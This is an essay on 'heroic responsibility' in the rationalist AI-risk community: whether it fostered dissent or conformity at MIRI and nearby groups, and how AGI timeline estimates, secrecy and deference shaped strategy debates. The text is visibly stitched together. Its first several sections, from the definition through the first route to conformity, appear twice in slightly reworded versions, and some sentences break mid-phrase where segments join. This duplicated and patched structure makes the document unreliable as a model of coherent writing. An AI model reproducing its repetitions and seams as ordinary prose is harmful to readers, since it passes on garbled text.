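# Heroic responsibility, urgency and conformity in the rationalist AI-risk community

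## What is heroic responsibility, and does it favour dissent or conformity?

Heroic responsibility is the idea that a person who takes on preventing some harm is accountable for whether it happens, regardless of the rules or who else is in charge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, named the idea in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction he published serially between 2010 and 2015. LessWrong, the online forum that grew up around his essays, defines it as the responsibility to get the job done no matter what, without passing any part of that responsibility to others.

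Yudkowsky also believed, and persuaded many of his readers, that advanced AI might kill everyone. For people who held both beliefs, the job was to ensure humanity's survival, and some thought they had only a few years to do it. They worked in small organisations on a problem nobody had solved, where a poor choice of strategy (which work to do to reach the goal) could use up the time that remained. Given their beliefs, it therefore mattered whether they felt free to question that choice. Heroic responsibility could encourage either dissent or conformity. People who feel responsible for the outcome have strong reason to speak up about a bad plan, but if they believe the job must be done whatever it takes, they may hear a colleague's objection as a wish to get out of it.

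### The community and the organisations

The rationalist community is made up of people and groups drawn together by Yudkowsky's essays on how to think well. He began publishing them in 2006 on a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and LessWrong opened in 2009. The essays cover probability, the systematic errors psychologists have found in human judgement, and following an argument even to a strange conclusion. Readers started to meet in person, and many moved to the San Francisco Bay Area. Some of them shared houses and employers there, so a conflict with a boss could also involve friends.

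The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded under another name in 2000, has been the community's main research organisation on the danger from advanced AI. It published Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), in which the two men dispute whether an AI system could improve itself to overwhelming power in a short time. The book includes, at length, an outsider's case against Yudkowsky's central prediction. One of its opening pages also describes Yudkowsky as the foremost researcher on recursive self-improvement and on "Friendly AI", then the usual term for AI that is safe and does good. A new employee might have gathered from the book that MIRI welcomed disagreement in print and had no doubt that Yudkowsky knew the most about the subject.

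The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), founded in 2012, teaches reasoning techniques in workshops that last several days and has had close ties to MIRI. Leverage Research, which Geoff Anders founded in 2011, was more adjacent to the rationalist community than part of it. Its members hoped to change the world through psychology, which they studied partly by working on themselves and one another. Their ambitions extended well beyond AI.

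### Changed opinion, self-censorship and the unasked question

Suppose that for a year nobody at an AI-risk organisation asks whether its mathematical work will be relevant to the systems companies are likely to build. This could have several quite different explanations.

Some members may have arrived with the doubt and lost it. If good arguments persuaded them, nothing has gone wrong. If they changed their minds because everyone they respected already agreed, that is conformity. Others may still have the doubt but keep it to themselves, which is self-censorship. Or the question may have occurred to nobody, because everyone learned the field from the same few papers, which treat the choice of mathematics as settled.

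These three effects leave different evidence. People tend to remember what they did not dare to say, so a friend who asks will hear about a hidden doubt, and so will an interviewer years later. Nobody remembers a question that never came up, so finding one requires comparing what an organisation did with what outsiders were asking at the time, or with what turned out to matter. Changed opinion is the hardest to detect, because a person who drifted towards the group will usually remember having been convinced. Testimony, which makes up most of the evidence from inside these organisations, is therefore much better at showing self-censorship than the other two effects, and a reader could easily conclude from it that fear of speaking was the whole problem.

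### What Harry tells Hermione

By chapter 75 of the novel, Hermione Granger and several other girls have been fighting older pupils who bully younger ones, and Harry has intervened using his own methods. Hermione objects that she would have done the responsible thing by telling Professor McGonagall and letting her take care of it. Harry answers that this is what someone playing the role of a responsible girl would do.

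Harry argues that if bullies beat up Hermione's friend Hannah after Hermione has made her report, the report has not helped Hannah and has affected only whom people will blame. In the passage that LessWrong reproduces, he tells Hermione that whatever happens, it is "always your fault". He rejects the excuses that she obeyed the school rules, that a teacher has taken charge, and that she did her best ("even trying your best isn't an excuse"). A heroine's job, he says, ends when she has done "whatever it takes to protect the other girls, permanently".

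Harry does not forbid Hermione to go to McGonagall. In a forum discussion of the scene, one reader proposed a simpler plan than Harry's: tell the professor, watch what happens, and escalate if the bullying continues. Another replied that this was a good example of heroic responsibility, because someone taking only ordinary responsibility would have stopped after telling her. On that view, people can delegate a task as often as they like, as long as they still care how it turns out. They can use institutions, and being heroic mostly means checking the results.

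It is also unclear what "fault" means here. In August 2012 Yudkowsky pointed LessWrong's readers to a Reddit thread on the chapter, recommending the replies rather than the opening post. The maker of an audio version quoted one of those replies in the HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes* (2012). The commenter held that fault hardly matters, and that responsibility refers to "what you are willing to do about it" rather than to what has happened. This is much milder than the words Yudkowsky gave to Harry, and the difference affects whether heroic responsibility favours dissent or conformity. Someone who thinks only about what to do next can easily drop a failed plan, but someone who believes that every failure is her fault has to blame herself first, and so may put off checking whether the plan has failed.

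### The case that it favours dissent

Harry makes no exception for leaders one admires, so what he says about "someone else being in charge" applies to one's own director as much as to McGonagall. A MIRI researcher who took chapter 75 seriously and thought the research plan could not succeed could not leave it to Yudkowsky to notice. Harry's remark about effort also favours dissent. If years of work on a plan that fails earn no credit, anyone who expects to answer for the result has a motive to test the plan early and to keep objecting if it looks weak.

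The podcast notes give a small example of the ideal working this way. Their author writes that his parents taught him the same concept of responsibility, and that it became one of the main reasons he began to doubt their religion, because the state of the world showed him that God did not live by it. This is one man's recollection, and a family differs from a research institute, but a critic inside MIRI would have had to do the same thing and turn the standard against the people who taught it.

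LessWrong's index of writing on the subject, *Heroic Responsibility*, includes two pieces by Yudkowsky that bear on dissent. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, from September 2008, he criticised himself, describing how he discovered that his earlier plan for building AI could have destroyed the world. In *Hero Licensing*, a long dialogue from 2017, he defended people who attempt things without the standing that others think they need. A junior employee could read that dialogue as permission to have opinions about strategy.

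Yudkowsky had warned against group agreement before he wrote the novel. His 2007 essay *Lonely Dissent* distinguishes joining a rebellion from being the first to disagree. Rebels have company and can feel daring, he argued, but a lone dissenter just looks foolish, which is much harder to bear. He therefore thought real dissent was rarer than people who pride themselves on nonconformity suppose. *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult*, from the same month, argues that any group with an unusual goal, however good, will drift towards devotion and insularity unless its members keep resisting.

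So the community's founder recognised the danger of conformity and did not ask for obedience. It is less clear how much his warnings helped. Readers can easily agree with a writer they admire that they should disagree more, without doing so. *Lonely Dissent* suggests another reason for doubt. People who worried about AI had already broken with ordinary opinion, but they had done so alongside others, and might have mistaken this for the harder task of dissenting alone.

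### Three routes to conformity

The opposing case rests on what happens when people in a group apply chapter 75 to one another, even if none of them misreads it.

**Doubt looks like an excuse.** Harry lists excuses that do not count, but he offers no way to tell an excuse from a good objection. "I don't think this plan can work" may be a very useful warning, or it may come from someone who is tired and wants to stop. Listeners can't easily tell which, and in a group that has trained itself to hear excuses, the speaker risks being thought to be making one. This leads people to censor themselves. Less visibly, a conscientious person will ask herself whether she is merely looking for a way out, and drop the matter before she has worked out what was bothering her.

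In a reply to *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral*, a LessWrong post of November 2025, a reader wrote that he judges people by how hard they seem to be trying to do what is right, and that someone who believes something but doesn't follow through on it at least loses points. He added that people are also culpable for failing to make sure they are right. This second standard should protect doubters. But colleagues can see effort more easily than they can see how carefully someone has checked their beliefs, so I expect that in practice they would judge each other mostly by the first.

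## What is heroic responsibility, and does it favour dissent or conformity?

Heroic responsibility is the idea that a person who sets out to prevent some harm is accountable for whether it happens, regardless of the rules or who else is in charge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, named the idea in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction he published between 2010 and 2015. LessWrong, the online forum that grew up around his essays, defines it as the responsibility to get the job done no matter what, without passing any of that responsibility to others.

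Yudkowsky also believed, and persuaded many of his readers, that advanced AI might kill everyone. People who held both beliefs saw their job as ensuring humanity's survival, and some thought they had only a few years to do it. They worked in small organisations on an unsolved problem, where a poor choice of strategy could use up the remaining time, so by their own reasoning it mattered whether they felt free to question that choice. Heroic responsibility could encourage or discourage such questioning. People who feel responsible for the outcome have strong reason to speak up about a bad plan, but if they feel they must get the job done whatever it takes, they may hear a colleague's objection as a wish to avoid the work.

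### The community and the organisations

The rationalist community consists of the people and groups that gathered around Yudkowsky's essays on thinking well. He began publishing them in 2006 on a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and LessWrong opened in 2009. The essays deal with probability, the systematic errors that psychologists have found in human judgement, and following an argument even to a strange conclusion. Readers started to meet in person, and many moved to the San Francisco Bay Area. Some shared both houses and employers, so disagreeing with a boss could also strain friendships.

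The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name, works on the danger from advanced AI. In 2013 it published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in which Hanson and Yudkowsky dispute whether an AI system could improve itself to overwhelming power in a short time. The book includes, at length, the case that Hanson, an outsider, made against Yudkowsky's central prediction. An opening page describes Yudkowsky as the foremost researcher on recursive self-improvement and on "Friendly AI", the term then used for AI that is safe and does good. A new employee might have gathered from the book that MIRI was willing to publish disagreement and that it regarded Yudkowsky as the leading expert.

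The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), founded in 2012, teaches reasoning techniques in multi-day workshops and has had close ties to MIRI. Leverage Research, which Geoff Anders founded in 2011, was more adjacent to the rationalist community than part of it. Its members studied psychology as a means of changing the world, and their goals went well beyond AI.

### Changed opinion, self-censorship and the unasked question

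If an AI-risk organisation goes a year without anyone there asking whether its mathematical work will be relevant to the systems companies are likely to build, there could be several quite different reasons.

Some members may have arrived with doubts about the choice of mathematics and lost them. Nothing has gone wrong if good arguments persuaded them, but if they changed their minds because everyone they respected already agreed, that is conformity. Others may still have doubts but keep them to themselves, which is self-censorship. Or the question may have occurred to nobody, because everyone learned the field from the same few papers, whose authors took that choice for granted.

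Self-censorship, unasked questions and changed opinions leave different traces. Someone who hides a doubt will tell a friend who asks, and will tell an interviewer years later, because people tend to remember what they did not dare to say. Nobody remembers a question that never came up, so finding one means comparing what an organisation did with what outsiders were asking at the time, or with what turned out to matter. Changed opinions are the hardest to detect, because a person who drifted towards the group will usually remember having been convinced. Most of the evidence from inside these organisations is testimony from a few people, which reveals self-censorship much better than it reveals the other two. A reader who relied on it alone could easily conclude that fear of speaking was the whole problem.

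### What Harry tells Hermione

By chapter 75 of the novel, Hermione Granger and several other girls have been fighting older pupils who bully younger ones, and Harry has intervened in his own way. Hermione objects that she would have done the responsible thing, which was to tell Professor McGonagall and let her take care of it. Harry answers that this is what someone playing the role of a responsible girl would do.

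If bullies beat up Hannah, one of the other girls, after Hermione has made her report, the report has not helped Hannah and has only determined whom people will blame. Harry still holds Hermione responsible. In the passage that LessWrong reproduces, he tells her that whatever happens, it is "always your fault". She cannot excuse herself by saying that she followed the school rules or that a teacher had taken charge, and "even trying your best isn't an excuse". In his view, a heroine's job ends when she has done "whatever it takes to protect the other girls, permanently".

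Harry does not forbid Hermione from going to McGonagall. In a forum discussion of the scene, one reader proposed telling the professor, watching what happened, and escalating if the bullying continued, which was a simpler plan than Harry's. Another replied that this was an excellent example of heroic responsibility, since ordinary responsibility would have ended with telling the professor. On this view, people can hand over a task as often as they like if they still care how it turns out, which mostly means checking.

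In August 2012 Yudkowsky pointed LessWrong's readers to a Reddit thread on the chapter, recommending the replies rather than the opening post. One reply, which the maker of an audio version quoted in the HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes* (2012), said that fault hardly matters and that responsibility is not about what has happened, only about "what you are willing to do about it". This is much milder than the words Yudkowsky gave to Harry, and the difference affects whether heroic responsibility favours dissent or conformity. Someone who believes that every failure is her fault may put off checking whether a plan has failed, because she would have to blame herself before dropping it, whereas someone who thinks only about what to do next can drop it easily.

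### The case that it favours dissent

Harry makes no exception for leaders one admires, so what he says about McGonagall applies equally to one's own director. A MIRI researcher who took chapter 75 seriously and thought the research plan was bound to fail could not leave it to Yudkowsky to notice. Harry's remark about effort also favours dissent. If years of devoted work on a plan that fails earn no credit, anyone who expects to answer for the result has a motive to test the plan early and to keep objecting if it looks weak.

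The podcast notes contain a small example of someone using the ideal this way. The writer recalls that his parents taught him the same concept of responsibility, and that it became one of his main reasons for doubting their religion, because the state of the world showed him that God did not live by it. He turned the standard against the people who had taught it to him, as a critic inside MIRI would have had to do, although this is only one man's recollection and a family differs from a research institute.

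LessWrong's index of writing on the subject, *Heroic Responsibility*, includes two works by Yudkowsky. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, an essay from September 2008, he criticised himself, describing how he discovered that one of his earlier plans for building AI could have destroyed the world. In *Hero Licensing*, a long dialogue from 2017, he defended people who attempt things without the standing that others think they need. A junior employee could take that defence as permission to have opinions about strategy.

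Yudkowsky had warned against group agreement before he wrote the novel. In *Lonely Dissent* (2007), he distinguished joining a rebellion from being the first to disagree. He argued that dissenting alone is much harder because the dissenter just looks foolish, without the company or sense of daring that rebels enjoy. He therefore thought real dissent was rarer than people who pride themselves on nonconformity suppose. In *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult* (2007), he argued that any group with an unusual goal will drift towards devotion and closed ranks unless its members keep resisting, however good the goal is.

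So the community's founder warned against conformity and did not ask for obedience. It is less clear how much his warnings helped. Readers can easily agree with a writer they admire that they ought to disagree more. And people who had broken with ordinary opinion by worrying about AI had, in the terms of *Lonely Dissent*, joined a rebellion alongside others. They might well have mistaken this for the harder act of dissenting alone.

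### Three routes to conformity

The opposing case depends on what happens when members of a group apply chapter 75 to one another, even if they all read it correctly.

First, doubt looks like an excuse. Harry lists excuses that do not count, but he offers no way to tell an excuse from a good objection. "I don't think this plan can work" may be a very useful warning, or it may come from someone who is tired and wants to stop. The two sound alike, and in a group that has trained itself to spot excuses, the speaker risks being thought to be making one. This leads people to keep their doubts to themselves. Less visibly, a conscientious person will apply the test to her own thoughts, ask herself whether she is just looking for a way out, and drop the matter before she has worked out what was bothering her.

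In a 2025 comment on *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous Dumbledore's Army, a reader writes that he judges people by how hard they seem to be trying to do what is right. Someone who believes a thing without following through on it at least loses points with him. He adds that people are also culpable if they take too little care to be right. That second standard ought to protect doubters, but colleagues can see effort every day and can seldom see care, so a group that holds both standards will probably judge mostly by effort.

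The next difficulty is that delay can harm people. In the bullying case, somebody gets hurt while Hermione waits for McGonagall. People who apply the case to human extinction can blame an afternoon's argument about strategy for everyone who will die if the work finishes an afternoon too late. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a calculation of this general kind in 2003. He estimated that each century of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses about 10^38 potential human lives, or some 10^29 every second. He concluded that haste is a mistake, because whether any of those lives happen depends on safety, and a small gain in safety outweighs an enormous delay. But only people who control the pace can choose to delay for the sake of safety. Those who expect someone else to build dangerous AI by a certain date have only until then to finish their work.

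Larissa MacFarquhar, who profiled extreme altruists in her book *Strangers Drowning*, compared their outlook to war. In wartime people have greater duties, and everyone is expected to show a zeal that would seem weird in peacetime. Her altruists live that way permanently. The comparison fits people who think the world may end within the decade, and it suggests why they might see a colleague who wants to reopen the plan as frivolous, even when nobody doubts her sincerity. Whether that is fair depends on how long the review would take and how many years remain, but someone who feels the deaths vividly may never work this out.

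The remaining route to conformity is through people who do not feel like heroes. Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, a nurse who wrote on LessWrong, described in *The Importance of Sidekicks* how talk of having an "aura of destiny" put her off because it implied ambition and being the one in control. A friend suggested another model, Samwise in *The Lord of the Rings*, who is competent but above all loyal to Frodo, and is the reason Frodo succeeds. She immediately recognised herself in him. She wrote that she would give her loyalty to someone who convinced her that his work was valuable.

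That condition is a real test, because the hero has to make his case before the sidekick joins. She does not describe a second test for when the plan or the evidence has changed. One reader illustrated the weakness by saying that if only one inhabitant of the Shire cared about destroying the ring, Frodo would probably set out alone, whereas Samwise would settle for some second-best mission that had a hero to follow. Another worried that self-declared heroes would exploit self-declared sidekicks. If ten people defer to one in this way, the organisation seems to have eleven people checking its strategy but has only one. The other ten need not be hiding anything, since they may have adopted the leader's view, or may regard strategy as his job and never think about it.

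This reasoning departs from chapter 75, where Harry rules out the excuse that somebody else is in charge. The attachment comes from living among people who admire heroes. Yudkowsky criticised that admiration too. In *Superhero Bias* he pointed out that fame makes a person's other virtues look larger. Gandhi faced police with riot sticks, but his celebrity protected him, while the unknown marchers beside him had no such protection and could expect no headlines. When Dixon-Luinenburg published her post on sidekicks, Yudkowsky endorsed it and apologised. This is some evidence that he was open to criticism, at least on the forum and about the ideal.

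### The argument over the ideal

LessWrong's readers have argued about heroic responsibility for more than a decade, and some of the early critics feared that it would produce too much dissent. Dixon-Luinenburg posted *A discussion of heroic responsibility* in October 2014, and it has 216 comments on LessWrong. Much of the argument was about hospitals, including what a nurse should do when she thinks a colleague is making a mistake and can't get anyone to listen.

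One reader answered that a hospital needs clear rules about who decides, because it cannot function if anyone may reopen any decision until everybody agrees. Accountability would also disappear, because nobody could blame Alice for an error without also blaming Bob for failing to stop her, then Carol, and so on. Another reader preferred the principle of subsidiarity, by which the person with the best position and training acts first and others support her unless she cannot do the job. He thought that the system usually has more information than the individual, and that people who fail to act usually have a sense of duty but cannot tell when the system is about to fail.

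These objections are good ones for a hospital but weaker for a small organisation trying to make AI safe. A hospital has long experience and sees every day whether its patients recover, so a nurse who defers is relying on tested practice. MIRI had neither. Participants in the same discussion also distinguished goals that someone must achieve once, such as inventing a technology, from care that a nurse must give repeatedly. With a one-off goal, people may not see that a plan is wrong until it is too late to choose another, and the harm from an unnecessary objection seems minor by comparison.

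Effective altruists, who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, have made a different complaint. One of them rejected the ideal because he thought human judgement too unreliable for it. In his example, if a hundred people each solve one per cent of a problem, the problem is solved, but if each tries to solve all of it and manages a hundredth of one per cent, ninety-nine per cent is left. He expected people under such a burden to cut corners that turn out to matter, to undervalue dull work such as management and maintenance, and to justify long shots by saying that "even a 1% chance" would be enough, when the true chance is nearer one in a million. He granted that a perfect reasoner would avoid these errors, but argued that people, who are not perfect reasoners, do better to lean towards the normal way of doing things.

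The man the critic was answering had praised ambition and urgency, and he did not change his view. He replied that people do far more harm by taking too little responsibility than too much, and that this harm goes unnoticed because nobody sees what was left undone. Both may be right, since the critic was advising a small group of already committed people and the other man was thinking of the world at large. On the narrower question of strategy, the critic has the stronger argument. A frank colleague could catch every error on his list. Someone who takes responsibility for the whole outcome needs such colleagues more than most people do, but is also under more pressure than most to go ahead without them.

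In November 2025 the LessWrong contributor johnswentworth explained the concept to newcomers using the example of a man who owns a car dealership. When a customer complains and every department passes the complaint to the next, the owner sees that he must settle it because nobody else will. He is also responsible if an employee fails to send out the advertisements, or if an outside agency loses them in its bureaucracy. Several readers objected that looking after one's own business is ordinary responsibility. One offered a better example, in which an employee in the legal department, perhaps only an intern, notices the neglected complaint and goes from one department head to the next until somebody takes it on. If the department heads' pride gets in the way, the intern can let them think it was their own idea, or threaten to go to the chief executive.

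The intern is admirable, but he is not a dissenter. He rescues a task that everyone already agrees somebody should do. He never asks whether the firm ought to be selling cars, and his most tactful method avoids contradicting anyone. So a person can take heroic responsibility every day, and be praised for it by colleagues, while nobody examines the plan. Employers don't always welcome even this much. Another reader observed that owners often dislike initiative in matters they want to control, and that hierarchies sometimes stop it.

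The reader who gave the example of the intern also gave that of E. D. Morel, a shipping clerk in the 1890s. Morel noticed that his company's ships carried guns and manacles to the Congo and came back with rubber. He worked out that this meant forced labour and took it upon himself to expose it. He objected to the whole enterprise and continued to oppose it after leaving the firm.

*Heroic responsibility is morally neutral*, published five days after the explanation for newcomers, points out that villains take heroic responsibility too. Martin Luther King could have decided that a national movement was not a job for one minister, and Osama bin Laden could have decided the same about global jihad and himself. Campaigners for new housing and the neighbours who fight each development may be equally determined. The author therefore asks readers to consider the goal before approving. Wei Dai, a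 long-standing contributor to the forum, has gone further and claimed that the ideal feeds the race between AI companies.

Dumbledore's Army makes a point about goals that also applies to strategy. Among people who all want to prevent extinction, those with a hopeless plan can be as tireless as those with a sound one. Neither they nor their admirers can tell from their effort whether the plan is sound, so somebody has to examine it separately.

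### What each reading predicts

If heroic responsibility mainly produces dissent, there should be a record of people at MIRI and related groups openly challenging their leaders' plan. If it mainly produces agreement, people should have voiced their doubts later and outside those groups.

| What to look for | If it favours dissent | If it favours conformity |
|---|---|---|
| When objections to the strategy appear | While the leaders can still change it | After the plan has failed, or after the objector has left |
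| Who hears them | The leaders, in meetings or in writing | Friends, partners, later an interviewer |
| What becomes of the objector | Often stays and goes on arguing | Goes quiet, or leaves and gives personal reasons |
| Who first raises a new strategic question | Staff as often as outsiders | Mostly outsiders |

None of these signs is decisive alone. People leave small charities because they are tired or want better pay, and Morel's case shows that leaving can be the most forceful way to object. A meeting without objections may reflect real agreement rather than conformity, because organisations of this sort attract people who already accept the plan.

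The two readings could both be true, of different people. The founders of such a group have defied nearly everyone by taking the danger seriously, and may go on defying each other. Those who join later enter a dissenting group that already has a leader, a plan and a reason to hurry. If so, we would expect the group to contradict outsiders without hesitation and a few senior members to argue freely about what to do, while junior staff seldom join in.

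## How soon was AGI expected, and how much rethinking did that leave time for?

How freely people at MIRI and nearby organisations could question their strategy depended partly on how soon they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at human level or above. They called their estimates of the years remaining "timelines". A year spent arguing about the plan would use up a fifth of a five-year timeline, but only a fortieth of a forty-year one.

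People usually give an AGI timeline as a median, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Someone whose median is 2034 may still see a one-in-ten chance of AGI within five years. If they also feel responsible for the outcome, they may well plan their work around that chance, because they would run out of time if AGI came that early. A person can therefore feel great urgency even when their median seems far off.

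### The scare of 2017

In a later forum discussion, one effective altruist mentioned the "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017". According to a reply, a couple of leading safety researchers had started to argue for AGI within about five years, mainly because they expected a lot from larger versions of existing systems. Two programs from the company DeepMind had also alarmed people. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AlphaZero mastered Go and chess in 2017 by playing against itself. Many others at the time apparently thought AGI was ten to twenty years away.

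In 2017 a staff member at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, asked colleagues, though not Bostrom, to draw a curve showing how likely they thought AGI was by each year. They did not see one another's curves. The medians of the eight curves were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The midpoint of the group was 2034, then seventeen years away.

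Five of the eight answers fell between 2032 and 2035, though nobody could adjust an answer on the day to match a neighbour's. Those five respondents may have reasoned from the same evidence, or they may have been talking to each other for months. The other three answers differ by as much as fifty-five years, a wide range for one small institute. The organiser published the figures only years later, in reply to Yudkowsky's complaint that Oxford's effective altruists had held bad timelines, and so had some interest in showing otherwise.

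People also disagree about how far the scare spread. One member of the community remembered people doubting whether students should start doctorates in machine learning, since AGI might arrive before they graduated. Another, who knew the Oxford researchers, could not recall anyone seriously suggesting this. A third had heard people say it, and wondered whether the Bay Area differed from Europe. A regional difference would matter because MIRI and CFAR were in the Bay Area, but all three people were relying on memory.

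Machine-learning researchers in general expected to wait much longer. In a 2016 survey, they gave a 50 per cent chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2058. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a new group surveyed in 2019 gave 2060 as the date for the same probability, while researchers from the earlier survey moved their date from 2062 to 2076. Anyone at MIRI who moved to an earlier date in those years was therefore going against the trend in the profession, though they might still have been conforming to their friends' views.

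### What MIRI's staff put in writing

The Oxford figures are not evidence of what MIRI's staff believed. In 2019, LessWrong readers collected several dated statements from MIRI in answer to Riceissa, a user who had heard that the leaders of MIRI and CFAR privately expected AGI very soon.

The earliest of these is from March 2016. Yudkowsky refused to name a year for AGI and said nobody else had good knowledge of the timing either. If he had to infer a belief from his own behaviour, he wrote, he seemed to be planning for AGI in 8 to 40 years, which would mean 2024 to 2056. He said he chose this range partly because he saw very little he could do in less than eight years, and if AGI took longer than forty there would be time to plan again.

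In January 2017 Yudkowsky made a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought the worry about AI fanciful. Caplan paid him $100 up front, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Someone who valued later money as highly as money now would break even on these terms if he thought the world had an even chance of ending by then. But Yudkowsky had the use of the $100 for thirteen years. If he valued money 3 per cent less for each year he had to wait, he would break even with a chance of about a quarter, and at 5.5 per cent with almost no chance. The bet is compatible with great alarm, but it doesn't prove that he thought the end probable. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan remarked that none of Yudkowsky's many followers had tried to make the same bet until Greg Colburn did.

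MIRI gave its fullest statement that April in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), which reported that senior staff had come to think shorter timelines more likely. The researchers had no consensus. Their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist by 2035, though they thought its arrival before then moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier. The reasons MIRI listed included that money and talent were flowing into AI, that leading companies had made AGI their stated goal, and that AlphaGo had outplayed professional Go players without any great conceptual advance.

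The new dates led MIRI to change its strategy. It gave more weight to its relationships with the companies and research groups already at work, because it expected few important newcomers to have time to appear. It also shifted its research towards work that might produce results sooner, on systems like those of the time. Nate Soares, who ran the institute, handed over some of his management duties so that he could spend more time on research and on choosing what to research. Urgency clearly prompted a rethink here, but it was done by Soares, who already set the strategy and whom MIRI named as responsible for the ideas in the statement.

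In the same document, MIRI predicted its research progress on a scale from 1 to 5 and listed its earlier predictions beside the results. On error tolerance, it had predicted a 3 for both 2015 and 2016 and gave itself a 1 both times. On "Vingean reflection", the study of how a system can reason about another that is smarter than itself, it had predicted a 1 for 2016 and gave itself a 4. Few charities publish their missed predictions this way. But these marks measure progress within areas MIRI had already chosen, and a 4 for Vingean reflection does not show whether anyone building AI will need the results.

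MIRI also announced that it would keep its new exploratory work private until at least late 2017, because publishing it might bring AGI slightly closer and researchers would have to stop to weigh that risk with each result. Management planned to reassess the programme in the autumn, but keeping the work private meant that fewer outsiders could contribute to that review.

Yudkowsky returned to the question of dates that October in an essay called *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. In the passage that MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reproduces, he argued that nobody can tell how many more insights AGI requires, and that people will be just as uncertain after the next breakthrough. He said they can either act anyway or wait until it is too late to help much. Because this argument for urgency gives no date, it doesn't help anyone decide whether the group can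 spare six months, which might be a hundredth of the remaining time or nearly all of it.

MIRI's plans did not all depend on AGI arriving soon. In a discussion of *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, someone speaking for the institute said that one of its research agendas assumed there might not be much time before AGI, which they described as a relatively pessimistic scenario. Its 2018 update, which a reader quoted to Riceissa, reported "significant uncertainty and disagreement about timelines inside MIRI". The writer would not feel comfortable with a plan that was safe only if timelines were short. MIRI's willingness to publish this disagreement is some evidence against a general fear of disagreement, though colleagues can differ by twenty years about when AGI will arrive and still support the same research.

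### Dates taken on trust

People further from the research often took their timelines from others. In *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)* (2018), Raemon wrote that over two years his estimate of the time until AGI had gone from between 25 and 100 years to roughly 10 to 30. He had read the arguments and followed DeepMind's results, but he admitted that a "somewhat embarrassing chunk" of his numbers came from what smart people he respected seemed to think, and that those people might be caught in a runaway information cascade. In an information cascade, each person reasonably treats other people's behaviour as evidence, so that many people end up acting on the judgement of the few who examined the question themselves.

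Ben Pace, Raemon's colleague, described the same thing in his answer to Riceissa. He thought many people had come to believe in short timelines because they saw that their leaders were frightened. He compared this to a cancelled train in Britain, when fifty people may walk to a new platform although only a few of them can see the board. He was worried that the leaders were very secretive when anyone asked for their reasons. Well-informed people at several organisations had recommended not sharing information about timelines at all.

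The secrecy led to rumours. An anonymous post claimed that MIRI's leaders had taken their alarming dates for AGI from one researcher at another organisation. A commenter called this "not even remotely reasonable". That surprised another commenter, who had heard a similar story from people at a conference and had half believed it for about two years because nobody contradicted it. Someone who knew the Oxford researchers recalled that in 2016 and 2017 people were interpreting brief, cryptic remarks they had heard third-hand, sometimes without knowing who had made them.

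Strategy is harder to discuss when people have taken their sense of urgency from others. A person who knows why she expects AGI in fifteen years can notice when one of her reasons weakens and argue that the group has time to reconsider. Someone who took the figure from a frightened friend has no reasons to re-examine, so he keeps it until the friend is less afraid.

Some people who expected AGI soon still advised taking time to think. Andrew Critch, a researcher who had been involved at MIRI, believed there might be only ten years left, yet he advised people with three years' savings to leave their jobs, study the field full time and work out what to do. Raemon, who wrote about this advice, took it to mean between six months and two years of study. Critch also suggested writing a plan down and showing it to two to four people who think in different ways. Raemon had once spent three increasingly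 miserable years telling himself that the world was burning, but he now compared the next ten or twenty years to a marathon.

Critch also wanted a hierarchy, in which people would work on specific problems and report to others who watched the big picture. He thought too few people were qualified for the second role. This arrangement may use scarce talent efficiently, but it gives most people a reason to leave strategy to others. Raemon's account of his conversations with Critch shows how such deference can develop. Critch would say something that sounded ridiculous, and Raemon would argue for an hour or two and be persuaded. After enough of these arguments, Raemon started giving Critch the benefit of the doubt.

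### "The AI Timelines Scam"

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published an essay called *The AI Timelines Scam*. She described an unnamed AI organisation that claimed AGI was probably coming within twenty years. Many of its reasons were secret, supposedly because anyone who learned them could build AGI sooner. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether such an organisation has alarming evidence or none at all.

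Taylor argued that people have motives to name an early date whatever the evidence. Project heads who want a large sum must claim that their work is worth the money, and work on AI looks more valuable if AGI is near. One of her examples was the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that a simulated human brain was ten years away and whose project later won a huge European grant. She also argued that the field punishes people who doubt its promises. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI research of the 1960s, colleagues at his university avoided having lunch with him.

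A reader who agreed with her guessed that she meant MIRI, and added that the whole industry exaggerates, since startups pass off human labour as AI. Another reader replied that this account was selective because it left out AlphaZero and other real advances, and that fakery at some companies is not evidence against the others. He thought current methods would probably not produce AGI by themselves but might with a few more insights. He also thought hype makes people too optimistic about how easy AGI will be, then too pessimistic when the hype fades.

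MIRI's publications only partly fit Taylor's description. Its April 2017 statement gave reasons that anyone could check, and its combined estimate left a substantial chance that AGI would come after 2035. A few months after Taylor's essay, Pace made a similar defence, pointing out that Yudkowsky had explained at length why AGI might come within a decade. Riceissa, who had already read those explanations, replied that the public statements did not sound like what people were saying in private. Taylor's complaint holds on that point, because outsiders could not compare the public statements with the private ones.

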